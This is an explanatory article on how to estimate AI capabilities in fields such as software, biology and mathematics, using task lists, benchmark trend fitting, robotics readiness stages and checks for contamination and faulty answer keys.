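# Estimating what AI can do in a scientific field from benchmarks, real use and expert testimony

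## What a qualitative estimate of AI capability is

A qualitative estimate of AI capability describes in words which tasks AI systems can do in a field, how reliably they can do them, how much human help they need, and by what date. Research funders, governments, AI laboratories and forecasters use these estimates to plan. The estimates draw on three kinds of evidence: benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule; evidence from real use, such as trials, surveys and work records; and expert testimony, which is what people who work in the field report or predict.

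The main published example of a qualitative estimate is Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report of about a hundred pages on software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. Epoch AI is a non-profit that studies the course of AI development. David Owen wrote the report and published an online summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, on 16 September 2025. Google DeepMind commissioned the work, though Epoch AI states at the front that the conclusions are its authors' own. The commission is relevant because DeepMind's own systems are prominent in two of the fields, molecular biology and weather prediction.

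### A useful estimate and a useless one

In molecular biology, for example, someone might estimate that by the end of 2027, an AI system given a laboratory protocol and an account of what went wrong will identify the faulty step nine times in ten, and that the biologist will have to check the answer but not redo the analysis. Anyone with a stack of failed experiments could test this invented estimate. It includes a number, but that number is the success rate on a specific task.

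Real estimates are usually looser. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which British officials use to test policies, describes three possible levels of AI capability in 2030. At the lowest, AI systems complete software and cybersecurity tasks that would take an experienced person days. They do well-defined errands about as well as a competent assistant, but they still need a human to step in occasionally, and they fall short on open-ended work such as strategy and negotiation. The office does not say how likely this scenario is. It is still a good description of capability, because a reader can compare it with a particular job and see which parts the AI systems could do.

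Epoch AI claims in a heading that AI will be at least as important as the Internet by 2030. This may well be true, but it doesn't specify any task, so the head of a biology laboratory couldn't use it to decide whom to hire. Two people could both accept it and still disagree about everything AI can do in that laboratory.

### Three kinds of evidence

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known software benchmark, shows the strengths and weaknesses of benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, it consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. An AI system receives a description of a bug and writes a fix, which a program then tests. The best systems scored around 70% when *AI in 2030* came out. Anyone can rerun the benchmark on a new system, so progress is easy to track over the years.

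Most of those bugs are simple, however, and the projects are so well known that a system may have seen the fixes during training. Benchmarks also tend to leave out work that rests on judgement, because their builders need answers that a program can check. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, measured part of what such automatic checks miss. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They could accept a change or send it back because it failed at its main job, broke other code or was poorly written. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that had passed the automatic tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. At that rate, a score of 60% would mean that maintainers accept about 30% of the attempts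 as they stand. That figure is probably too low for a system that can revise its work after a reviewer's comments, as human programmers do.

Evidence from real use avoids artificial tasks, but it depends on who is using the system and which system they use. In August 2025, METR began an experiment on programmers' speed, but a growing number of programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI (METR, 2026). If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the measured gain is too low, and METR concluded that its data were unreliable. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up. A survey of enthusiastic early adopters would probably overestimate the gain.

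Evidence from real use also lags behind what AI can currently do. The productivity figure in *AI in 2030* is based on trials of a coding assistant that began in late 2023, nearly two years before the report. Records of use also cover only the kinds of use that already exist. Epoch AI points out that the wide use of coding assistants under close supervision is strong evidence that assistance helps programmers, but only weak evidence about when AI agents will be able to work alone.

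People in the field can identify where the work gets stuck, which benchmark scores and usage records don't show. Epoch AI quotes Matthew Higgins, a malaria researcher whose group had struggled for years to work out the details of a protein. Once the researchers combined their own model with a structure predicted by AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, they could see how the whole protein worked. An outsider would not have known that this structure was the obstacle. The example shows that AlphaFold sometimes saves a lot of time, though, as Epoch AI notes, one such story cannot establish how much it saves on average.

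Experts may not be familiar with the newest systems. The same report quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who in 2024 compared working with OpenAI's o1 model to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. His testimony was careful and first-hand, but by September 2025 o1 was an old model and the best scores on mathematics benchmarks had risen steeply. Most researchers test new systems far less diligently than Tao does, so an expert's opinion needs a date and the name of the system it is based on.

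### Capability, deployment and impact

Much confusion about AI in science comes from conflating capability, deployment and impact, which can happen years apart. Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it up well for the task. Deployment is the use of that capability in people's work. Impact is the resulting change in outcomes, such as cheaper software or patients who recover. The Government Office for Science made a similar distinction in its 2026 scenarios. After comments from reviewers, it separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use AI, two questions it had previously treated together.

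Drug development shows how long the delay can be. If an AI system helps a team find a better molecule in 2026, the team still has to take it through laboratory work, three phases of human trials and regulatory approval. Epoch AI estimates that the trials and approval together take about eight years. At that pace, a molecule that enters trials at the end of 2026 would reach patients around the end of 2034, and most drugs approved in 2030 would have entered trials by about 2022. AI could therefore transform early drug research in 2026 without visibly affecting approvals in 2030.

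Eight years is typical, not a minimum. McNamee and colleagues' *Timelines of translational science* (2017) gives an average of 9.4 years in clinical trials for 102 drugs that American regulators approved between 2010 and 2014. For 2011 to 2020, *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives about 10.5 years from the first phase of trials to approval, including 1.3 years of regulatory review. Drugs for rare diseases can move faster. Demirci's *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* reports a median of 7.2 years from first trial to application, and one drug, adagrasib, took only 2.9. At that pace, a molecule that entered trials in early 2027 could just about reach the market in 2030. So Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* seems right to say, cautiously, that "few if any" of the drugs approved by 2030 will have benefited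 from the AI tools of 2025.

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists no AI-discovered drug with full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration as of October 2026. The candidate closest to approval, zasocitinib, awaits a decision in early 2027, and whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. The lack of approvals doesn't show that AI is weak at early drug research, because time saved at that stage would take a long time to show up in approvals. AI may be able to save the most time there, since Epoch AI cites a median of twenty-eight years between the start of research on a new biological target and the first trials of a drug against it.

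In software, the same three things happen much closer together. A programmer can try a better coding system on the day it comes out, see within minutes whether the code runs, and usually undo a mistake easily. A single estimated date for "AI in science" would therefore be wrong for at least one of these fields.

### Why words, and what they cost

A benchmark score, a measured speed-up and a mathematician's opinion have no common unit, so combining them into one figure would require weights, and the choice of weights would hide judgements that readers ought to inspect. A single figure also conceals unevenness. A system that is excellent at searching the literature and useless at planning experiments could get the same overall mark as one that is mediocre at both, though a laboratory would use the two differently. This is partly why the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, designed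 its scales of AI capability to be understandable to policymakers.

Words such as "substantial" and "reliable" mean different things to different readers, and an author can later stretch them to fit whatever happened. Researchers also can't average two written descriptions or plug one into an economic model. Authors can partly address these problems by saying how sure they are of each claim. Epoch AI does this for AI assistants in research, ranking its claims from most to least certain. It considers it almost certain that scientists will get assistants comparable to the ones programmers had in 2025, but is less sure how much faster scientists will work as a result.

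The Government Office for Science leaves out likelihoods altogether, arguing that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. That is reasonable for broad stories about the world in 2030 that are meant to test policies against surprises. It seems less persuasive for a narrow claim about one task and one date, where giving a probability would take little effort and would let others check the author's judgement later.

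How much these drawbacks matter depends on the user. Government planners can work directly from a description. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios, written for the OECD as a baseline for similar analysis, and Britain's health department has already adapted them to health and social care. Funders and forecasters often want figures as well. In a reader comment printed in Epoch AI's report on its work in 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026), Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving writes that the timing of advanced AI is a central question for its AI grants, and that its analysis often uses values from Epoch AI's reports. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took the recent rate of progress from an index that combines many benchmarks, because a quantitative model requires a number. Rohin Shah of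 Google DeepMind reports using a related method to understand the laboratory's internal models. For readers like these, a description in words has to accompany the numbers and explain what they represent.

### The premise of *AI in 2030*

Evidence is enough to estimate what AI can do now, but an estimate for 2030 also needs a reason to think that current trends will continue. Epoch AI finds that reason in the growth of computing power, or "compute". The compute used to train the largest AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If investment keeps up, Epoch AI expects this growth to continue to 2030, when the largest models would use about 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025 (fourfold growth for five years gives 4⁵, or 1,024). Nobody can say in advance how much compute it will take before AI begins to succeed at a task it cannot do at all. Once scores have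 risen above what guessing would produce, though, more compute has usually improved them fairly regularly. Epoch AI's premise is therefore that growth in compute makes progress predictable on benchmarks that are already improving.

Training compute and benchmark scores are related, but only loosely. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, compute accounts for about 45% of the variation in scores between models. Epoch AI forecasts individual benchmarks by fitting curves to the best scores by date, without using compute as an input. Compute is the argument for expecting those curves to continue.

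The premise does not help with tasks on which AI has made no progress. Epoch AI's example in 2025 was proving a substantial new theorem without human help, which AI systems did in 2026. It also cannot be used to predict when general intelligence will arrive, because nobody knows which missing abilities more compute would provide.

A common objection is that better algorithms matter more than computing power. Epoch AI agrees that algorithms are vital, but sees their progress as part of the trend, because the most important ones, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, are general methods for using more compute. Some evidence also suggests that researchers need large amounts of compute to develop new algorithms.

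Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, brought abrupt gains on several benchmarks. Epoch AI counts them as support for its approach, because many researchers had predicted that something of the kind would be necessary, and because the training method behind them itself improves with more compute. It also admits that such breakthroughs are hard to foresee from existing results, and that capabilities could improve faster than it predicts if compute is not the bottleneck. Its projections are therefore closer to a lower bound than to a best guess, at least for benchmark scores. They are not necessarily a lower bound for usefulness at work, which benchmarks may measure poorly.

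The other objection is that models can learn only from the data available. Epoch AI answers that public text, images and other material will support at least a few more years of growth, and that developers can increasingly use compute to generate training data, such as worked solutions to problems. This is a good answer for mathematics and software, where a computer can check many of the solutions, but a weaker one for molecular biology, where each new measurement requires an experiment. Epoch AI itself quotes the US National Academies' judgement that, apart from genetic sequences and molecular structures, data in the life sciences are fragmented and good training data are scarce.

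## Dividing a research field into tasks

A trend in benchmark scores applies only to the tasks in the benchmark. Someone who starts with the available benchmarks will describe only the part of a field they cover, and may not notice how much is missing. Epoch AI, in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), calls this "streetlighting", meaning that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure. The remedy is to list the field's tasks first and then look for evidence on each one.

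### Making the list

O\*NET, a catalogue of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks, is too broad for dividing a research field into tasks. Its first task for computer research scientists, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything they do. Epoch AI therefore drew up its own list for AI research from published work and brainstorming. The list has more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. One group of tasks, for example, consists of monitoring training runs and catching and fixing problems. Interviews can also supply such a list, as Owen showed in *Automation of AI R&D* (2024).

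How finely to divide the work is a matter of judgement. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. By that rule, "analyse the results of an experiment" should be at least two tasks in biology: running the standard statistics, and deciding whether a strange result is a discovery or comes from a contaminated sample.

The next step is to rank the tasks from easy to hard by length, openness and ease of checking. Length is the time a skilled person needs. Openness is how much of the problem the person has to define before solving it. Ease of checking is how quickly someone can tell whether the result is right, compared with doing the work again. Long tasks tend to be open and hard to check, but not always. A mathematician may need months to find a proof that a computer can check in minutes. A one-word answer about whether a compound is toxic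 may take months of experiments to confirm. Where the three measures give different rankings, recording them separately is better than forcing the task into one position.

The list should then show the evidence for each task, whether a benchmark, a record of use or an expert's account, and mark any task that has none. It is worth specifying the exact terms of a claim only after this is done: the system, its tools, human help and budget, how often it succeeds, and by what date.

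### The software and biology lists

Epoch AI made lists of this kind for *AI in 2030*. The lists for software engineering and biology desk research (biology done at a computer) run roughly from easy to hard. The evidence dates from September 2025.

| Task | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|
| **Software engineering** | |
| Complete snippets of code | AI had solved simple benchmarks; assistants were in wide use and raised productivity in trials |
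| Fix small real bugs that come with automatic tests | Steady progress on SWE-bench |
| Write well-defined scientific code from a description | Steady progress on SciCode and RE-Bench; prominent engineers reported working this way |
| Do freelance jobs worth hundreds to thousands of dollars | Steady progress on SWE-Lancer |
| Solve professional hacking exercises | Steady progress on Cybench; an AI system had found a new flaw in the SQLite database software |
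| Reproduce a research paper's results in code | Early progress from the paper alone; steady progress with the original code as well |
| Solve large open-ended problems, such as building a new database | "Arguably no benchmark thoroughly covers this" |
| **Biology desk research** | |
| Answer school-level questions | AI had solved the benchmarks, but reliability was still a problem |
| Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions | Steady progress on GPQA |
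| Answer open-ended questions about laboratory protocols | Steady progress on ProtocolQA and BioLP |
| Answer well-defined questions about recent papers | Steady progress on LitQA |
| Carry out complete analyses of biological data | No clear progress on BixBench, then new; steady progress on easier benchmarks |
| Answer open-ended research questions and propose hypotheses and experiments | No end-to-end benchmark; demonstrations suggested progress |

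Small changes in a task can make it much easier or harder for AI. Reproducing a paper's results looked much harder when the AI system had only the paper than when it also had the code. In biology, AI systems had already solved some multiple-choice tests about protocols and the literature, but were still improving on protocol questions without answers to choose from. Fields also differ in how easy their work is to check. Epoch AI judged desk research in biology hard to check, unlike software.

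The last row of each list is nearly empty, but it covers the work that would change the field most. Without the row on open-ended problems, the software list would have six tasks, all with evidence of progress. Once AI systems reached the top of those benchmarks, a reader might conclude that they could do software engineering. Epoch AI warns against this conclusion because real engineering problems are often longer and less clearly defined.

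The flat scores on BixBench were evidence that AI systems were struggling with complete analyses in 2025, but an empty row, where a task has no benchmark, is not evidence of failure. The mathematics list in the same report had no benchmark for proving substantial results, but AI systems went on to prove some in 2026.

These rows have no trend to extend, so estimates for them have to draw on demonstrations and expert opinion, and are less certain. Epoch AI did this for biology, citing "co-scientists", AI systems that propose hypotheses and experiments. A demonstration shows that a system succeeded at least once, but not how many bad hypotheses the researchers threw away.

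### Rating abilities instead of tasks

In June 2025, the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* argued that task lists are a poor way to describe AI progress. A modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, and most of them draw on several skills that AI may affect differently. The OECD instead rates AI on nine human abilities, each on a five-level scale. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and a system at level 5 would reproduce every aspect of the human ability.

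A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them. The scales draw on benchmarks where possible, along with competitions and studies of individual systems. Benchmarks are most common for the middle levels. The ratings depend much more on expert judgement for the higher levels and for abilities that lack formal tests, such as creativity and social interaction.

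The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* assigns AI a level if it consistently and reliably shows most of the abilities in that level's description. For language, the experts placed large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on the border between levels 2 and 3. The models made things up, reasoned poorly and could not learn as they went along, but the experts gave them level 3 because the models met most of the other requirements. Since "most" is open to interpretation, another group could reasonably have chosen level 2.

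The first ratings describe the best systems of November 2024:

| Level | Abilities |
|---|---|
| 3 | Language; creativity; knowledge, learning and memory; vision |
| 2 | Social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; robotic intelligence |

No single system earned all nine ratings. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, earned the creativity rating, while language models were typically at level 2. Symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules and are used for work such as planning deliveries, rated highest in problem solving, where the OECD's *From PISA to AI* puts language models at level 1. In social interaction, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO both got level 2, GPT-4o mainly for its memory and AIBO for having a body, basic perception and a sense of identity.

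The levels are not equal steps, so a rating of 2 out of 5 does not mean that AI is 40% of the way to human ability. Because the experts put past achievements at the bottom of each scale and unsolved problems at the top, current systems almost inevitably land in the middle.

The OECD planned its first update for early 2026, to cover newer reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. On Futurium, a European Commission website, the project team named keeping the indicators up to date as one of its two priorities for the year. By June 2026, the project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, showed no revised ratings. It did present a new index, which *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) describes in detail. The index compares the abilities of AI with those that each occupation requires. The gap is smallest for routine information processing and administrative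 work, and largest for jobs that need contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding and responsibility for complex decisions. The 2024 ratings are now too old to describe current AI. In particular, the level 2 rating for problem solving is hard to reconcile with the theorems that AI systems proved in 2026.

Rating abilities works better than rating tasks for comparing hundreds of occupations or deciding what schools should teach. Nine abilities are few enough to explain to a minister, and they stay the same while jobs change. Ability ratings are much less useful to the head of a biology laboratory, who can't tell from a problem-solving rating whether an AI system will find the mistake in a protocol. The nine abilities can still be used to check a task list for gaps. For example, neither of the two lists from *AI in 2030* includes a task that requires handling objects.

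### What a list drawn up at a desk omits

Epoch AI left out laboratory robotics because it seemed less clearly within the scope of AI, but this excludes much of what biologists do. Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Desk*, interviewed 12 scientists who do physical work in laboratories and in the field, mostly at their workplaces. One was a neuroscientist who records brain activity in rats. His group spends about six months acquiring and training the animals and three months building the implants by hand. The surgery usually takes eight hours and once took about sixteen. He uses AI mainly for the data analysis at the end, which is the only part of this work that a list of desk tasks would include.

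The other interviewees described work that is just as easy to overlook. A biochemist has to move between rooms and machines in the right order while her cells are still alive. A primate researcher in the Republic of Congo built apparatus out of driftwood and can tell about 15 chimpanzees apart by sight. A fusion scientist has to judge whether a measurement is good enough to keep when there may be only ten chances to take it. Several interviewees solder, saw, glue or mix chemicals, often without formal training.

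Based on the interviews, it also seems useful to record where each task happens and how much harm a mistake could do. One fusion laboratory bans phones, laptops and paper notebooks from its clean room, so a chatbot would be useless there however good its answers were. The neuroscientist worried that bad advice during surgery could kill a rat and waste months of training. He might welcome a system that is right 95% of the time for data analysis but find it unacceptable in the operating room.

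The interviews are good evidence that these tasks exist, but weaker evidence that AI can't do them. The biochemist said that AI could not plan a whole experiment because it lacks information about how her laboratory's stations fit together. A system with a floor plan and a timetable might do better, but the study did not test this. The interviewees were also few, mostly early in their careers, and probably more open to AI than average. Interviewing junior staff is partly an advantage for listing tasks, because they do much of the physical work. In an earlier interview study that Hou and colleagues cite, professors and industry scientists thought only of using AI for desk work.

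Some physical tasks include a desk task. The primate researcher asked ChatGPT by voice which blade to use on acrylic, and a psychologist used it to diagnose a faulty graphics card when she was about to cancel a day of experiments. These questions should have their own rows, since AI can already help with them even where no robot could do the rest of the job.

### Judging physical tasks

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) provides a useful model for physical work. Their study for Epoch AI covers 14 industrial, household and navigation tasks. They looked at how reliably robots do each task, how fast they are compared with a person, what they cost, and whether the skill transfers to new objects and places. They then assigned each task to one of five stages, from early research to commercial production.

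Their definitions are unusually precise. To pass the furniture test, a robot must assemble something comparable to a particular IKEA dressing table, sturdy enough for normal use, in no more than four times as long as an average person takes. It must not have trained on that model of furniture. To pass the cable test, the robot must connect at least three types of cable inside a standard computer case, and the computer must then start.

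Defining the task this precisely changes its rating. Rivière and Denain put it in their second-lowest stage, "significant limits in lab", because no robot had attempted the job inside a cramped case. Without that constraint, cable insertion sounds nearly solved from the reported figures. In one experiment, a robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, at 27 seconds each. The battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability for humanoid robots that plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed.

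A robot's success rate also depends on what it handles. DYNA Robotics reported 99.4% over 24 hours of folding napkins, while Physical Intelligence reported 95% on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Physical Intelligence's lower figures may be the greater achievement, especially since its robot also folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main bottleneck and advise readers not to assume it without a demonstration.

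They worry less about speed. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but can work 20 hours a day. That is 2.5 times as long as an eight-hour shift, so a robot that is ten times slower would still do only a quarter of what a person does in a shift. Slowness matters less in a home, where the owner can go out while the robot works. For cost, the study often gives the price of the machine, such as $130,000 for Figure's humanoid, rather than the cost of a finished task.

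Only two of the 14 tasks, picking warehouse items and underwater inspection, had reached full commercial production. A warehouse can be arranged around its robots, and small errors of position rarely matter underwater. Many laboratories are more like homes than warehouses. One scientist whom Hou and colleagues interviewed said that when a pipette falls on the floor, he has to put down whatever he is holding, replace the pipette and perhaps change his gloves.

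The stage assigned to a task depends on the evidence available and on how the task is defined. Rivière and Denain had no official reliability figures for underwater vehicles, so they inferred a rate well above 99% from years of commercial use, which is plausible but indirect. They placed cooking in the lowest stage partly because their definition requires the robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. An easier definition might have put cooking in a higher stage, so a stage is hard to interpret without the task's definition.

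### Making "AI will help biologists" checkable

As worded, this claim is almost certain to be true, since one biologist saving one hour would be enough. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* makes more specific predictions. It splits its author's job at Epoch AI into tasks and gives dated probabilities that AI will be able to do each one. For example, it gives a 10% chance that AI will be able to transfer an article from Google Docs to two websites by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. A task counts as done only if the author would want to use the result in practice. For writing tasks, the AI can have two rounds of comments from colleagues.

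For biology, the row on complete data analyses is a good candidate. The details below are invented, but they show what has to be specified.

| Term | Choice |
|---|---|
| Task | Use raw data on gene activity in treated and untreated cells to find which genes changed, and write up the result |
| System | The best general-purpose AI system on public sale |
| Tools | Standard analysis software and the internet |
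| Human help | A one-page brief and one round of answers to questions |
| Budget | $100 and 24 hours per dataset |
| Success rate | An experienced analyst would use at least 80 of 100 analyses without redoing them |
| Date | 31 December 2027 |

Most of these choices close a loophole. With internet access, the system might find a published paper containing the answer, so the datasets should be unpublished. Without a budget, someone could run the system a thousand times and submit the best attempt. The limit on human help matters because "AI did the analysis" can describe very different amounts of human involvement. In its list for AI research, Epoch AI rates automation from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. The claim above is close to a 4, where AI completes most of a task from a general request under human supervision.

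Whether an 80% success rate would help biologists depends on how long it takes to check the AI's work. Suppose an analysis takes a person ten hours, and checking the AI's version takes one. If the person redoes the one in five that fail, the average time per analysis falls to three hours (one for checking, plus a fifth of ten). If checking takes eight hours, the average is still ten, so the AI saves no time.

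This claim still covers only one desk task. A fair test of "AI will help biologists" would need several claims, including some about bench work. One might be that a robot can move cell cultures between the incubator, workbench and centrifuge for a month, in a laboratory where it has never trained, and lose no more of them than a technician would.

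## Reading benchmark scores and extending their trends

If a task on the list has a benchmark, a forecaster can extend the trend in past scores to predict when AI systems will reach a given level. The arithmetic takes a few minutes, but it is harder to choose which scores to start from and to work out what a high score would mean for someone who does the task for a living.

### The procedure in *AI in 2030*

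Epoch AI explains in an appendix that it picks benchmarks relevant to the field, such as SWE-bench Verified for software, and collects scores from leaderboards and model announcements. It keeps only the scores that were the best when they came out. A small, cheap model from 2026 may do worse than an expensive one from 2025, and including both would make the best systems seem to improve more slowly than they did. Some cases are borderline, because developers may publish a score long before they release the model, or leave it unclear how they ran and graded the test. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI kept scores that companies had produced with private methods, and noted that the public leaderboard alone would give a similar trend.

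The next step is to rescale the scores so that 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect result:

rescaled score = (raw score − chance score) / (1 − chance score)

On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing gets 25% right on average, so a raw score of 70%, corrected for guessing, is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.60. If the answer is a long number or a formula, guesses are almost never right, and the correction barely changes the score.

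A benchmark's maximum score can be harder to determine than its minimum. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, 0 is the starting code's performance and 1 is that of human experts, but a system can score above 1. Epoch AI set the maximum at 1.5, the low end of its estimates, and noted that the choice had little effect while scores were far below it. By the end of 2025 the best score was 1.13, according to Epoch AI's review of a forecasting survey. That is 75% of 1.5 but 62% of 1.82, the average theoretical maximum across the seven tasks. At that level, the choice of maximum noticeably changes the forecast.

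Epoch AI then fits an S-shaped curve to the scores by date. The usual one is the logistic curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here p is the rescaled score at date t, t₀ is the date at which the score reaches one half, and k is the steepness of the curve. The curve climbs slowly at first, quickly in the middle, and slowly again as it approaches 1, which it never passes. Taking log-odds turns it into a straight line:

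ln(p / (1 − p)) = k(t − t₀)

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% about 1, 88% about 2 and 95% about 3. Fitting a line to the log-odds is easy by hand, but it gives more weight to scores near 0% and 100% than fitting a logistic curve directly to the scores does.

On the log-odds scale, a gain of a few percentage points also counts for more at low scores than at middling ones, which readers often miss. A rise from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.71 in log-odds, close to the 0.81 gained between 10% and 20%, and far more than the 0.20 gained between 10% and 12%. Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that his early forecasts were too slow partly because he didn't appreciate this.

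The last step is to calculate a 90% prediction interval, a range that should contain the actual score nine times in ten. Epoch AI bases it on the scatter of past scores around the curve, which it assumes is normally distributed, and on the uncertainty in the fitted values of k and t₀. Epoch AI warns that the true uncertainty is larger, because the interval assumes that scores follow an S-curve and that whatever drove past progress will continue.

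The method's September 2025 forecast was that AI systems would solve SWE-bench Verified in 2026, RE-Bench in 2027, and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath perhaps as early as 2027. Epoch AI notes that other researchers have used such curves as a baseline, particularly for benchmarks where scores have already reached the middle of the range.

### A forecast for FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI puts the best score at the end of 2024 at 2%, or 24% if OpenAI's o3 is included. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, and by September 2026 it was 94%, according to Todd. FrontierMath has several tiers of difficulty, and the calculation below assumes that all these scores cover the same tiers. This assumption needs checking before anyone relies on the series, because adding or dropping a hard tier would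 change the score even if the AI systems stayed the same.

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 draws a line through the log-odds of the scores at the end of 2024 and 2025 and extends it by nine months. The score at the end of 2025, 40.7%, has log-odds of −0.376. The forecaster adds three quarters of the rise in log-odds over 2025 to that figure and converts the result back to a percentage.

| Score at the end of 2024 | Log-odds | Rise during 2025 | Predicted log-odds, end of September 2026 | Predicted score |
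|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% (with o3) | −1.153 | 0.776 | 0.206 | 55% |
| 2% (without o3) | −3.892 | 3.515 | 2.260 | 91% |

The two forecasts differ by 36 percentage points, although both starting scores date from the end of 2024. The line from 24% starts after o3's jump, so it extends only the following year's gains into 2026, while the line from 2% includes the jump as part of a normal year's progress. Straight lines through the raw percentages would have predicted 53% and 70%, and would eventually have passed 100%.

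The forecast from 2% was 91%, much closer to the actual 94% than the forecast from 24%, but this doesn't show that the lower starting point is generally better. Progress in 2026 was faster than either line implied. Going from 40.7% to 94% in nine months is a pace of about 4.2 log-odds a year, compared with 3.5 for the line from 2% and 0.8 for the line from 24%. The 91% forecast looks so accurate partly because percentages bunch together near the top of the scale.

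When the starting score is very low, a few right or wrong answers can also shift the forecast by a few percentage points. If the earlier score had been 1% instead of 2%, the same method would have predicted 94%, and if it had been 3%, the prediction would have been 88%. A line through two points also fits them perfectly, so there is no scatter from which to calculate an uncertainty interval. It is much better to use every record score, with its exact date, and to publish the forecasts from several reasonable starting points. If they differ as much as 55% and 91%, the range shows the uncertainty better than either number.

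A forecaster sometimes has a reason to prefer one starting point. In early 2025, Todd was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the speed-up on three measures was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which AI laboratories had targeted and where a computer can easily check the answers. This is a good reason to start from the recent trend when forecasting FrontierMath scores, but a weaker one for a benchmark of open-ended biology questions.

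### Why a chance-level score supports no forecast

A system that only guesses has a rescaled score of 0, and the log-odds of 0 are minus infinity, so no line can pass through that point. Measured scores vary randomly around chance, and this may look like a trend. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing alone will usually produce from 17 to 33 right answers, so a rise from 24 to 31 is very weak evidence of improvement.

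Better measurement would help only slightly, because the early part of an S-curve looks much the same whether the steep part is near or far off. If the log-odds of success on a task rise by 1.5 a year, the score would be about 0.06% five years before it reaches 50%, and about 0.00003% ten years before. Both would show up as zero on any benchmark of ordinary size.

In 2024, systems that predict which small molecules will bind to a protein struggled to beat chance on a benchmark from the company Leash Bio. Their scores gave no basis for predicting whether the problem would be solved by 2030. A forecaster could instead look for a benchmark that also scores intermediate steps, as the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench does with its subtasks. Systems may begin to complete those steps before they can finish a whole task.

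### Checking what a score means

Even a curve that fits the scores perfectly can mislead if the scores do not measure the task on the list, for example because a system can reach answers by shortcuts. Many FrontierMath problems have numerical answers so that a program can mark them. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that a system might find some of these answers by brute force, despite the designers' efforts to prevent it. A high score would then overstate the system's mathematical reasoning.

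Models can score much higher on tests that check only the final answer than on tests that require a written argument. When *AI in 2030* came out, language models had largely solved AIME, an American school competition with whole-number answers. Their scores on USAMO, the proof-based olympiad for which AIME helps select entrants, had only recently begun to rise sharply. The olympiad problems are also harder, so the format explains only part of the gap, but a claim about proving theorems still needs evidence from written proofs.

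Leaked questions also raise scores without any improvement in ability. To prevent this, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. In one problem, an agent has to find a paper about a five-dimensional spacetime, rework its equations for four dimensions and solve them numerically. This took an author of the spacetime paper about a day.

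These precautions were good but incomplete. Some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues could not rule out leaks. They also ran every agent with and without web search. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 problems with web search and 46 without it, so it was rarely just looking things up online. They infer that the leading models have memorised much of the physics literature. Knowing the literature is an advantage in research, unlike knowing the answers to a test. But turning off web search would not reveal whether a model had seen the questions in training.

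Epoch AI worries less about models overfitting to a test when it forecasts over several years, because older benchmarks had the same problem and the underlying abilities improved anyway. This reasoning seems right for a broad trend, but it's less reassuring for a claim such as "at least 80 analyses in 100", where a few leaked questions could decide whether a system passes.

Answer keys can be wrong too. Chandra and colleagues at first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several more problems. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Without this check, the best system would have lost points for correct answers. The check cannot catch an error that the system and the specialist share, though two wrong calculations will rarely agree on a long decimal.

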